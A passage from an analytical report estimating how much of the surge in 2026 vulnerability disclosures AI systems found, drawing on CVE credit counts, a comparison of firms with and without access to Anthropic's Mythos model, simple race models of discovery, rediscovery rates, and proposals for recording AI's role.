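In this example, AI's share falls when only severe flaws count, but it may not fall in other cases. Across all public records, Lbath and colleagues found that flaws credited to AI were rated critical or high about as often as other flaws from the same issuers.

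## What the public vulnerability records show

From January to October 2026, OpenSSL and curl published about 130 vulnerabilities between them. In the same period, all issuers published 89,749 CVE records, for everything from operating systems to obscure website plugins. Lbath and colleagues found that 2,290 of these records, or 2.6 per cent, named an AI system as the finder, far below AISLE's twelve out of twelve.

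### Records that name an AI finder

The 2,290 include records that name only the AI system's operator.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Records naming an AI finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |

The 268 records almost certainly cover the whole of 2025, but Lbath and colleagues do not state which months they counted, and this affects the growth rate. They found about 2,600 AI-credited records since 2018. The two figures in the table add up to 2,558, which leaves only about 40 for all the years before 2025. If the 268 stopped at October 2025, those 40 would also have to include November and December. AI-credited records were growing 8.8-fold a year from July 2025, and at that rate those two months alone would have produced more than a hundred.

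On that reading, the monthly average rose about tenfold, from 22 to 229. The totals rose only 8.5-fold, from 268 to 2,290, because the first covers twelve months and the second ten. In 2025, at most 268 of 39,638 records, or 0.7 per cent, named an AI finder.

In every quarter of 2026, between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent of records named an AI finder, even though the monthly total of all records nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records that credit AI thus grew at about the same pace as the rest, so they cannot account for the surge by themselves. Either something else increased the other 97 per cent, or people also used AI to find many of those flaws and the records don't mention it.

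### How low or high the true share could be

The bounds on AI's share follow from the first-finder fraction. Only 43 per cent of the 2026 records name any finder, so 57 per cent belong in the "unknown" group. If AI found none of those, its share is

2,290 / 89,749 = 2.6 per cent.

If AI found all of them, its share is

2.6 + 57 = about 60 per cent.

Better records of who found what would narrow this range. Mosk's database of finders lists a finder for 73 per cent of records, compared with 43 per cent in the CVE list alone. His figures cover January 2024 to October 2026. If the 73 per cent figure also holds for 2026 alone, the finder is unknown for only 27 per cent of records, and the upper limit falls to about 30 per cent.

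Both upper limits assume that every person named in a credit worked without AI, which is certainly false. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) describes a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. The researcher Naveen Sunkavally found it by giving Claude a couple of basic prompts, and he called the result "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". A record that credited only him would look like a human find. Since any named person may have worked this way, the true upper limit is close to 100 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

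The lower limit is more reliable but not exact. It may include some flaws that AI companies' employees found without AI, and the companies' lists contain errors. When Garrity compared two of Anthropic's lists, one contained 70 CVEs and the other 82. A difference of 12 hardly affects a total of 2,290, but it could matter in a count of one company's finds.

### VulnCheck's count

In July 2026, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reported 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. The company merged two lists, one of them Garrity's own record of finds credited to Anthropic.

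Garrity started that list in April by searching every CVE record for the word "Anthropic". According to VulnCheck, the search returned 75 records, but 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' add-ons for them. He kept the 40 whose credits named Anthropic or researchers connected with it. Of these, 28 were in Firefox, nine in wolfSSL, and one each in OpenSSL, FreeBSD and the web server NGINX Plus.

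Not all of the credits on these 40 records mention an AI system. All 28 Firefox records name seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". The OpenSSL record names three people and their employers, AISLE and Anthropic, but no AI system. Garrity's list includes both kinds of record.

Mosk's database treats the Firefox wording differently. When a phrase like "using Claude" names an AI tool, the database counts the people as the finders and records the tool separately. The same 28 flaws therefore add 28 to Garrity's list of AI-related finds but none to Mosk's count of flaws found by AI systems. The rules differ because Garrity wanted to know what Anthropic's researchers had found, while Mosk needed to follow individual researchers over time.

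The other list came from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted discoveries. VulnCheck does not explain how Berkeley decides that a discovery was AI-assisted, so the 1,061 probably include discoveries in which the AI worked with different levels of autonomy.

VulnCheck's total of 1,061 would be roughly 3 per cent of the CVE records published in the first half of 2026. The company added 495 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of exploited flaws in that period and says they equal 1.4 per cent of the CVE records published, which implies about 35,000 records. The true share is lower if some of the 1,061 date from before 2026.

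This is close to the 2.4 to 2.8 per cent that Lbath and colleagues found. The agreement suggests that the counting is reliable, but it is weak evidence about AI's real share, because both counts depend largely on someone having said publicly that AI was involved.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent, so the comparison would reveal only a large difference.

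### Why the total more than doubled

Since few records mention AI, a sudden rise in the total number of records might be a better sign of AI's influence. The ten-month total grew by 50,111 between 2025 and 2026. Records that name an AI finder account for 4 to 5 per cent of that growth.

Two thirds of the growth came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Google's Chrome and Microsoft. An issuer can publish more records because people report more flaws to it or because it has changed how it works. VulnCheck, for example, says it scaled up its work issuing CVEs in the first half of the year. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, lists further causes, including issuers clearing old backlogs, more security advisories on GitHub and the continuing growth of software.

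These explanations don't fit every case. By May, GitHub was issuing almost six times as many CVEs as a year earlier. Garrity quotes Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub as saying that no reporter accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the volume and no project for more than about 7 per cent. One company emptying its backlog would not produce that pattern. Chrome's disclosures rose even faster, by 563 per cent. Garrity suspects that a combination of Mythos and Google's own models was behind the rise, but he had no confirmation of which tools Google used. He also warns that AI may not be responsible for all the increases he lists.

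Lbath and colleagues found three other changes that would make sense if much of the AI use went unmentioned.

Software vendors, open-source projects and hosting services issued 2.8 times as many records as in 2025. In the years from 2019 to 2025, this group's output had never grown by more than 1.3 times in a year. If it had grown by 1.3 times again, the total would have been less than half of what it was:

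(2.8 − 1.3) / 2.8 = 54 per cent above the earlier maximum.

That excess shows how many uncredited AI finds there could be. It is not an estimate of AI's share, because it also includes any increase from backlogs or policy changes.

The number of different people and organisations credited also rose, from 3,987 to 10,326. Finders with no earlier credit received 70 per cent of the credits, up from 51 per cent in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. AI tools that anyone can use are the most obvious explanation for the increase in newcomers, and tidier administration seems unlikely to have caused it.

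The third change is a rise in records of old bugs. From July to October 2026, issuers published 6 to 11 times as many records per month of severe bugs at least ten years old as in 2025. This fits reports of AI finding flaws that generations of programmers had missed, but most of the increase reflects the rise in all records. Outside the Linux kernel, the bug's age is known for only 2 to 3 per cent of records, so the finding may not hold for other software.

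Together, these changes make it likely that AI took part in far more than 2.6 per cent of the finds. The records do not show the actual share, because they contain no comparison with a 2026 without AI.

### Comparing firms with and without Mythos

Mosk made such a comparison without using credit lines. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to some large US firms but not others. If access to the model leads to more finds, the firms with access should have disclosed more vulnerabilities than the firms without it, no matter whom they credited.

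His main group has thirteen organisations. Twelve were launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation, and IBM joined in May. He compares them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and many makers of routers and cameras. None of these firms could have joined, because Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from all its models in September 2025, seven months before the launch.

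The method is called difference-in-differences. It compares how much each group changed, not how many vulnerabilities each group has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we follow one firm from each group:

| | Vulnerabilities per month before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with access | 30 | 90 | 3 times |
| Firm without access | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |

It would be wrong to conclude that access tripled the first firm's disclosures, because disclosures also grew at the firm without access. If the first firm would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the second, it would have reached 45. It disclosed 90, so access doubled its total:

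3 / 1.5 = 2.

Mosk does the same calculation with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction (ln 3 − ln 1.5 = 0.69 = ln 2). He adds one to each firm's monthly count first, because many of the Chinese firms disclosed nothing in some months and zero has no logarithm. He compares the six months before the launch with the six months after.

His main estimate is 0.784, which means that firms with access disclosed about 2.19 (*e*^0.784) times as many vulnerabilities as they would have if their disclosures had grown at the same rate as those of the Chinese firms. At their earlier average of 29 a month, this is about 36 more per firm each month.

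The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk tests this and finds that the groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the partners had access. He also finds no effect when he pretends that the launch took place a year earlier. Finally, he checks whether China had begun to hold back vulnerabilities, because that would make the US firms' growth look too large. He finds that disclosures for Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month.

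Other versions of the comparison give quite different effect sizes. The last column of this table, calculated from his estimates, shows the share of the firms' disclosures after the launch that would not have appeared in that period without access, if the estimate is right.

| Comparison | Estimate | Increase in disclosures | Share due to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms (main estimate) | 0.784 | 119% | 54% |
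| Chinese firms, using counts instead of logarithms | 1.136 | 211% | 68% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | 63% | 38% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | 40% | 29% |

The estimate from counts is higher because it gives more weight to the largest firms, whose counts grew the most. Microsoft's monthly count rose from about 100 vulnerabilities before the launch to 592 in June through September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671.

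The third row accounts for Chinese firms being unable to use any of Anthropic's models. US firms could buy Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, two months before the launch. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February onwards, the effect of Mythos is smaller but still clear. This version seems the fairest measure of what Mythos itself added, but the main estimate is better for the broader question of what access to Anthropic's models added.

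The comparison with non-Chinese firms avoids the differences between Chinese and US disclosure rules, but it covers only the first two months after the launch. In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations without naming them, so outsiders could no longer tell which firms still lacked the model. Before the launch, Oracle, which was not one of the thirteen, disclosed 28 vulnerabilities a month, and from June to September it disclosed 719 a month. It may have received Mythos in June or used other tools.

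### Who found the additional flaws

If Mythos caused the increase, the firms' own security teams should have found most of the additional flaws. The average firm with access published about 4 internally found vulnerabilities a month before the launch and 32 afterwards. But reports from outside also rose, from 18 to 54 a month, and flaws without a known finder rose from 7 to 30.

Outsiders account for about 42 per cent of the increase, the firms' own teams for 32 per cent and unknown finders for the rest. The outsiders' share is the best reason to doubt that Mythos alone produced the difference. Some outsiders may have had access to Mythos through another partner. For example, a flaw that Google's staff found in an Apple product would count as external. But most independent researchers had only public models. Those models were also improving, and more people may have used them to examine Microsoft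 or Google products than Chinese routers.

Mosk also considers whether the firms were publishing a backlog of old findings. An issuer usually reserves a CVE identifier when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw. The number of flaws disclosed within three months of that date rose sharply, while the number disclosed later did not change. The median time from reservation to disclosure fell from 75 days to 22. This makes a backlog unlikely, although a firm that finds a flaw itself might reserve the identifier only when the repair is ready.

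The additional flaws included kinds that AI cannot check easily. Memory errors rose by about 90 per cent relative to the Chinese firms. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose by about 105 per cent, and those with a high impact by about 150 per cent.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. None worked for a firm with access to Mythos. Some had specialised in the software of firms that did have access, and now had to compete with those firms' security teams, who were using Mythos.

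After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the thirteen firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer vulnerabilities there than the comparison with other researchers would predict. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. A researcher's chance of having any credited find in a given month did not change. Mosk concludes that people kept looking for vulnerabilities but moved to code where they did not have to compete with the model.

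Most researchers find very few vulnerabilities, so the large percentage drops represent small numbers. For the 981 who had done more than half their work on the thirteen firms' code, the drop amounts to about one fewer vulnerability per researcher in that code every two years. Their finds in that code were already falling gradually during 2025, before the launch, so part of the drop may be unrelated to Mythos.

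Human researchers outside these firms also reported more flaws in the firms' software. Reports that came only from people with no credit in 2024 quadrupled, while those that named someone credited in 2024 roughly doubled, so the specialists accounted for a smaller share of a growing total.

If people experienced at finding bugs move from one vendor's code to other code and nobody replaces them, AI's share of the bugs found in the vendor's code rises even if AI finds no more than before. The bugs these people find in the other code lower AI's share there.

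### What Mosk's result means for AI's share

The 54 per cent in the table of estimates doesn't depend on credits, but it can't replace the 2.6 per cent. It estimates how many disclosures would have been missing without access to Mythos, not how many flaws AI found first. If Mythos finds a flaw in May that a person would otherwise have reported in June, AI is first to find it, but the six-month total is the same as it would have been without the model.

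The Chinese firms in the comparison also had access to AI, through weaker domestic models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos 57.2. Any bugs the Chinese firms found with their own models reduce the measured effect of Mythos. For both reasons, the share of bugs that AI found first at the thirteen firms could be higher than 54 per cent. The many outside reports could mean the share is lower, because some of the increase that Mosk attributes to access may have come from people working without AI.

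The thirteen organisations Anthropic chose are large US ones with widely used products, and most have big security teams. A small company with the same model might find as many flaws but have nobody to check and repair them. Mosk could also count only the flaws that firms disclosed. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, whereas his main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month for all thirteen together. The model probably increased the number of flaws found by much more than the number disclosed.

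The study has little data on open-source projects. Most of the thirteen organisations sell commercial products, although parts of those products, such as much of Chrome, are open source. The exception is the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Its count changed little, from 9 vulnerabilities a month before the launch to 13 in April and May and about 10 from June to September. These figures evidently exclude the Linux kernel, which has thousands of records in Mosk's data. One organisation with so few records is not enough to establish that access made almost no difference across open source.

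### How 2.6 per cent and 100 per cent can both be true

AI's share of all records is an average in which each project counts according to how many records it has. The twelve OpenSSL vulnerabilities from January make up about 0.01 per cent of the records for January to October. Even if AI had found every flaw that OpenSSL and curl published in those months, the two projects would contribute only

133 / 89,749 = 0.15 percentage points

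to the overall share. To raise that share by one point, somebody would have to name AI on another 900 records.

Most records concern software that gets much less attention than OpenSSL. Before Glasswing launched, a third of the records for software from firms outside the thirteen came from three issuers that specialise in small web applications and plugins for WordPress, a program for building websites. AI companies gain little publicity from finding flaws in little-known plugins, and the individuals who search such code have little reason to credit AI.

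Missing credits explain little of the gap. Every vulnerability in OpenSSL's January release has a named finder, so a closer comparison excludes the 57 per cent of records that name nobody. The 2,290 AI finds are at most 6 per cent of the remaining records, which number about 38,600. The rest of the difference must come from the choice of an exceptional release, real differences between projects, and people who used AI but credited only themselves.

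An invented example shows how easily the two kinds of figure can diverge. Imagine that ten famous projects publish ten vulnerabilities each, and the records credit AI with 80 of the 100. A thousand little-known projects publish 9,900 between them, of which the records credit AI with 99. The overall share is

(80 + 99) / 10,000 = 1.8 per cent.

Someone who follows the famous projects would say that AI finds four out of five vulnerabilities, while someone who counts all the records would say fewer than one in fifty. Neither would know if people had also used AI, without saying so, to find half of the other 9,801 flaws in the little-known projects.

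## How search effort and timing change the share

If every public record stated who found the flaw and how much of the work an AI system did, the first-finder share would be accurate, but it would still not measure how good AI is at finding flaws. Credit goes to whoever reports a flaw first. Skill helps, but so does searching for longer, starting earlier or choosing code that nobody else is examining.

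### The race to each flaw

Suppose AI systems would find a particular flaw in a released program at rate *a* and people would find it at rate *h*, with neither search affecting the other. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of finding the flaw on any day when it is still there is 0.5 / 365, and finding it would take two years on average.

On each day of the search, the odds that AI rather than a person finds the flaw are *a* to *h*. They are the same on every day, so it doesn't matter when the race ends. In symbols, the chance that nobody has found the flaw by time *t* is *e*^(−(*a* + *h*)*t*). Multiplying this by *a*, the rate at which AI would find it at that moment, and adding up over all times gives

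∫ *a* *e*^(−(*a* + *h*)*t*) d*t* = *a* / (*a* + *h*).

Now suppose that people find such flaws at 0.5 a year. An AI system is no better than they are at noticing a mistake, but it searches nine times as much, so its rate is 4.5. It will be first on

4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5) = 90 per cent

of the flaws. People would have found every one of them without it, after two years on average. The AI system has done something useful, since users get their fixes sooner, but its 90 per cent doesn't mean that nine tenths of the flaws were beyond human reach.

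The rate of finding a flaw is roughly effort multiplied by skill, where skill means the chance of finding the flaw per hour of searching. A 90 per cent share alone therefore doesn't show how skilled the AI is. It could come from nine times the effort with equal skill, equal effort with nine times the skill, or 90 times the effort with a tenth of the skill.

AI companies can put a lot of effort into a search. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a search of the Linux kernel that found 948 validated flaws, each of which lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The search cost $1.2 million in model fees, enough to pay six experienced researchers for a year at an assumed $200,000 each.

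The AI agents searched the Linux kernel at a speed people would struggle to match. *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of agents chose the parts of the kernel most worth checking, about 7 per cent of more than 40 million lines. A second group went through that code in 12 hours and listed 2,308 possible bugs. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, to read those roughly 2.8 million lines once. We can't conclude anything about skill from the 948 exploits without also knowing how many hours people had spent on the same code and what they found there.

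The formula works for any number of competitors, because each one's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If ten equally good teams search the same library equally hard, each gets 10 per cent of the credit. AISLE's split credit at OpenSSL fell from 97 per cent in January to 7 per cent in June. More rivals alone could have caused that fall, even if AISLE's system had not become any worse.

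### Where the simple model fails

Real flaws don't all have the same rates. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. For 50 of them, AI's rate is 0.9 a year and people's is 0.1. AI is worse at finding the other 50, where its rate is 0.04 and people's is 0.16. After a year, the two sides have found about 41 flaws, and AI found about 30 of those first, or 74 per cent. If both keep searching until they have found everything, AI will have been first on 45 flaws of the first kind and 10 of the second, or 55 per cent of the total. The early share is higher because the flaws that suit AI tend to be found sooner.

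The model also treats finding a flaw and reporting it as the same event. Anthropic has reported only a fraction of its candidates, so an AI company can hold a real flaw for months before a maintainer hears of it. With a delay of *d* years, AI gets the credit only if no person reports the flaw in the meantime, and its share becomes

*a* / (*a* + *h*) × *e*^(−*hd*).

In the example with nine times the effort, a six-month delay lowers the share from 90 to 70 per cent, even though the AI finds the same flaws.

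The searches are also not independent. Stenberg has described how people run each newly published curl fix through their models to look for similar mistakes. One find therefore helps everyone find related flaws faster, especially anyone with an AI tool ready to run on the day of the announcement.

### When people look elsewhere

AI's share can also rise because people search less. Suppose AI finds ten flaws in a well-known project in one year and people find another ten. The next year AI finds ten again, but some of the people have moved to other software, and those who remain find four. AI's share rises from 10 of 20 flaws (50 per cent) to 10 of 14 (71 per cent), although AI has not improved.

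The people who left may do just as well in their new project, as this invented example shows:

| | AI finds | Human finds, before | Human finds, after | AI's share, before | AI's share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known project | 10 | 10 | 4 | 50% | 71% |
| Less-known project | 5 | 5 | 11 | 50% | 31% |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 50% |

In the well-known project alone, AI appears to be taking over, even though the total across all projects has not changed. Mosk found that specialists moved away from the code of firms with Mythos, which suggests that some of this is happening. People may also leave for other reasons, such as the end of curl's bounty.

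A change of tools has a similar effect. If the researchers behind six of the first year's ten human finds had switched to an AI agent and found the same six flaws with it, the AI share would be 16 / 20, or 80 per cent, with no increase in the total number of flaws found. Whether those six count as AI finds depends on the rule for identifying the finder, but under most rules the share would jump in the year the researchers switched.

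### The first search of old code

Many of the flaws that AI has found are old. Anthropic says many of those Mythos Preview found had been in the code for ten or twenty years. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. A searcher with a new method benefits only once from the backlog of bugs that earlier methods missed.

Suppose that a library contains 85 old flaws that people would probably never notice. Its programmers also add ten new flaws a year, which AI and people are equally good at finding. An AI system then searches the library every year:

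| Year | Old flaws found by AI | New flaws found by AI | New flaws found by people | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 93% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The first year's figure is accurate, and the AI did find 60 flaws that people had missed. But it would be a bad forecast of later years and a bad estimate of how AI compares with people on code written this year.

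Very old flaws account for only part of the result at OpenSSL. Without the three that dated from around the turn of the century, AISLE's share in January 2026 would still have been nine out of nine. But the backlog includes every flaw that was already in the code when the new kind of search began, even if programmers had added it only a year or two earlier.

The advantage can return whenever a better tool appears. Fuzzing uncovered its own backlog of bugs, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which started in 2016, had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by August 2023. AI systems have since found many more flaws in similar software. At curl, AISLE found six vulnerabilities in August after two other AI tools had found none. Each new tool may turn up another batch of bugs on its first search, so the share probably declines less smoothly over four years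 than the table shows.

### Famous targets and published successes

The best-known shares come from the software that AI companies search hardest, because the companies choose their targets deliberately. OpenAI's team said it picked Linux because the kernel runs Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers, and because so much of its code is open to attack. AISLE wrote in June that curl particularly interests researchers because "the easy bugs are long gone". These reasons are sensible, and flaws in such software do matter more.

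Publicity can then attract more searching. Stenberg's post saying that Mythos had found only one vulnerability in curl may have led to more AI finds there. AISLE attributes the record eighteen vulnerabilities in curl's June release to the post. AISLE has good reason to know what prompted its own work, and its researcher reported the flaw in the HTTP/2 option on 20 May, nine days after the post. It is less clear how much of the rest was due to the post, because reports to curl had been rising since March.

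A company also decides which results to announce. Suppose that its tool is first on 30 per cent of flaws in every project, apart from luck, and that it searches twenty projects which disclose ten flaws each. The chance that it gets six or more of the ten in any one project is only 4.7 per cent. The chance that this happens in at least one of the twenty is

1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰ = 62 per cent.

The company could then publish an accurate post about the project where it found 60 per cent or more. A reader who didn't know about the other nineteen projects would think the tool twice as successful as it is.

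Totals depend on the choice of targets too. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports that an AI system belonging to the security company Palo Alto Networks found and confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects within two months. Seventeen projects written in PHP accounted for 2,740 of these, an average of 161 each, while the 2,197 JavaScript and TypeScript projects averaged about 1.3 each. A company that wanted an impressive total could get one much faster by searching a few large web applications than by searching thousands of small packages. Unit 42 gives the number of projects it searched, which most announcements about a single famous target do not.

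### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Finding a flaw first matters less if somebody else would have found it a week later than if it would have stayed hidden for ten years. The first-finder share doesn't capture this difference. Rediscovery rates are the best available evidence on it, but they range from below 1 per cent to over 40 per cent.

The usual low estimate comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They studied flaws whose finders had kept them private. According to Lbath and colleagues' summary, other people found about 5.7 per cent of such flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during the usual 90-day private period is 1.4 per cent.

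Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure the same year in *Taking Stock*. They looked at flaws reported to the makers of browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that someone else independently found 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year.

The evidence from 2026 is more varied still:

| Flaws | Found by someone else | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Private flaws (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% | One year |
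| Flaws reported to software makers (Herr and colleagues) | 15–20% | One year |
| 14,090 flaws in 3,915 projects (Unit 42) | 85, or 0.6% | Mostly 2 to 8 weeks |
| 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities, January 2026 | 1, or 8% | Before the release |
| 18 OpenSSL vulnerabilities, June 2026 | 6, or 33% | Before the release |
| 9 OpenSSL vulnerabilities, 25 August 2026 | 4, or 44% | Before the release |

Unit 42 compared its 14,090 findings with public sources and found only 85 matches (0.6 per cent), most of them published two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them. It takes the overlap as a sign that many organisations are now scanning open-source software independently. Some others clearly are, but such a small overlap would be just as consistent with few people looking at these projects.

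The short period explains much of the low figure. If the average finding was one or two months old at the time of the comparison, 0.6 per cent corresponds to roughly 4 to 7 per cent a year, which is close to the RAND estimate. The true rate is probably higher, because another finder's report stays private until the bug is fixed. Maintainers might also class some of the findings as ordinary bugs, which would never have a match in a vulnerability database.

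Obscurity is a weaker explanation for the low match rate than it first appears. Most of the projects were small, and 98 per cent were written in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. But 7,973 of the findings were in the other 82 projects, about 97 in each. Even if all 85 matches were in those 82 projects, only 1.1 per cent of the findings there would have matched.

Duplicate rates are far higher at OpenSSL because many capable teams have been searching one library and because its maintainers see every private report. They learn of a duplicate within days, whereas an outsider comparing lists has to wait for publication. Stenberg also sees duplicates at curl but gives no rate. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues, and attackers were trying to use it before the agreed private period ended. Linux maintainers now ask reporters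 to treat any bug found with an AI model as public, which makes sense if anyone with a similar model could find it.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI found "were being publicly discussed", which would be about 316 of 948. If other people had raised these flaws before OpenAI's search in mid-October, OpenAI was not the first to find a third of its list, and the rediscovery rate is close to OpenSSL's in June. If the discussion started afterwards, some of it may have been about OpenAI's own reports and patches. In either case, the kernel's rule would make the figure high, because reports that another project would keep private appear on public mailing lists. It is safer to treat this figure as a sign of heavy overlap in Linux than as a rate to compare with the others.

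The number of flaws in the code also affects how many two searchers will both find. Suppose each finds ten flaws and all flaws are equally easy to find. The expected overlap is 10 × 10 / 20 = 5 flaws if the program contains 20, but only 0.1 if it contains 1,000. Real flaws are not equally easy to find, and both searchers will tend to find the obvious ones, so the actual overlap should be larger.

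Unit 42 ran several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, including 185 (79 per cent) that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 (67 per cent) that no other model found. This suggests that the projects contained many more flaws than any one model could find. Chance also played a part, since HoF-Bench showed that the same model finds different flaws when it repeats a search.

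A rediscovery rate also gives an estimate of *h* in the race model, if *h* is the combined rate at which everyone else finds a given flaw. At 5.7 per cent a year, *h* is about 0.06. A single team searching hard enough to find a given flaw within a year on average has a rate of 1, so it will be first with probability 1 / 1.06, or 94 per cent, and would get nearly all the credit even with ordinary skill. AISLE may well be more skilled than that, but a serious search could produce about twelve out of twelve in code that others were examining so slowly.

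### Whether the flaws will run out

Mozilla argues that the number of defects is finite. If that is true in practice, the current wave of discoveries is a one-time clean-up, and the high AI shares of 2025 and 2026 are part of it. Some security practitioners also expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code. Others, including Alex Gaynor and Stenberg, argue that fixing bugs one at a time does not eventually lead to bug-free software.

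A program of fixed size has a finite number of mistakes, but searchers may not remove them faster than programmers add new ones, and each better tool may reveal mistakes that earlier tools could not reach. It matters whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, the terms Bruce Schneier used in 2014. A thousand fixes make little difference if vulnerabilities are plentiful, but if they are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable part of the total and searchers should often rediscover the same ones.

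Earlier research did not settle this. In 2005, Eric Rescorla found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software. A year later, *Milk or Wine*, by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, found that reports of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD had declined after years of audits. The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview found was already in the code when that paper was published. The decline was real, but reports can fall because searchers have found most of what their methods can detect, even though other flaws remain.

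The same doubt applies to the empty scans of curl in August, which came shortly before two releases with 34 vulnerabilities between them.

The 2026 records don't yet support the idea that flaws are running out. CVE records were still rising in October, and Lbath and colleagues see "no sign of exhaustion so far" in the code whose age they could determine. Old bugs' share of the dated records was also 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in 2025. If searchers had nearly run out of old flaws to find, that share should have been shrinking.

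Linux shows the same pattern. Kernel releases from 6.9 to 6.19 typically had around 500 CVEs each, but the number has since risen to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). Because the kernel's threshold for a CVE is so low, this is partly a count of repairs. OpenAI's work gives stronger evidence that many unknown flaws remain. In an early run, its agents reported 200 successful demonstrations, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had accidentally used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned, according to Markovic.

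CVE records lag behind discoveries, however, because so many reported findings still await a patch. Even if every AI system stopped finding anything new today, fixes and records for earlier finds would continue to appear for months. If AI systems were running out of bugs to find, the first sign would be fewer valid findings from scans for the same effort. Lbath and colleagues based a forecast scenario on what happened after fuzzing and audits were introduced. In it, the number of records crediting AI peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months. The scenario is a reasonable guess, but the date of the peak comes from the expectations of three practitioners.

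If the old flaws run out, the AI share will depend on new code, and it may then fall because AI catches more flaws before release. Suppose programmers write 100 new flaws in a year and an AI reviewer catches 80 of them before release. Those 80 never appear in public vulnerability records. Of the 20 that reach users, people find 15 and AI finds five. The published first-finder share for AI is 5 / 20, or 25 per cent, even though AI caught 85 of the 100 flaws.

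## How the share could be measured

In that last example, the 25 per cent correctly shows who first reported the flaws in released software. Readers often want to know something else, such as how good AI is at finding the flaws that exist, or how many would have stayed hidden without it. The answers to these questions can differ widely for the same project.

Suppose a library contains 100 flaws and its maintainers disclose 40 of them in a year. AI reported 30 of the 40 first, and people reported the other 10 first. The AI later found four of those 10, so it found 34 in all. Suppose we also knew that people would have found 12 of the AI's 30 within the year anyway and missed the other 18.

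| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the disclosed flaws first? | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| What fraction of the existing flaws did AI find (its recall)? | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| What fraction of the disclosed flaws would have stayed hidden that year without AI? | 18 of 40 | 45% |

Public records can supply only the 75 per cent figure, AI's share of the flaws found, and only if they show who found each flaw. To measure recall, the share of existing flaws that a search finds, researchers have to test people and AI on the same code. To learn how many flaws would have stayed hidden without AI, they need to compare software that AI searched with similar software that it did not.

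### A field for how each flaw was found

The easiest improvement would be for issuers to record AI's part when they publish a record of a flaw. The CVE Program's record format already lets them credit a person as the finder and an AI model as a tool, but it has no standard way to show how much of the work the tool did. A researcher who asked a chatbot to explain one function and a company whose agent searched the whole codebase on its own could both list the same model as a tool.

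Issuers could start now, because the current format allows extra fields whose names begin with "x_". One such field could give the AI's level of autonomy, from A0 to A5, along with the model, the harness and the date of the first report. The field should cover only how the bug was found, not how the report was written.

Persuading people to fill it in would be harder. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, found no credits in the 570 GitHub records he checked. Kroah-Hartman, the Linux maintainer, replied that most issuers leave the field empty, partly because of the "squabbling" over whom to name. Syed accepted this as an argument against making the field mandatory. A question about AI would probably cause more squabbling, since the answer could take credit away from a person.

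Other databases would also have to copy the new field. Syed looked up 43 records that did have credits, and the credits were missing from all 43 copies in the US National Vulnerability Database, which has no field for them.

### Asking a sample of reporters

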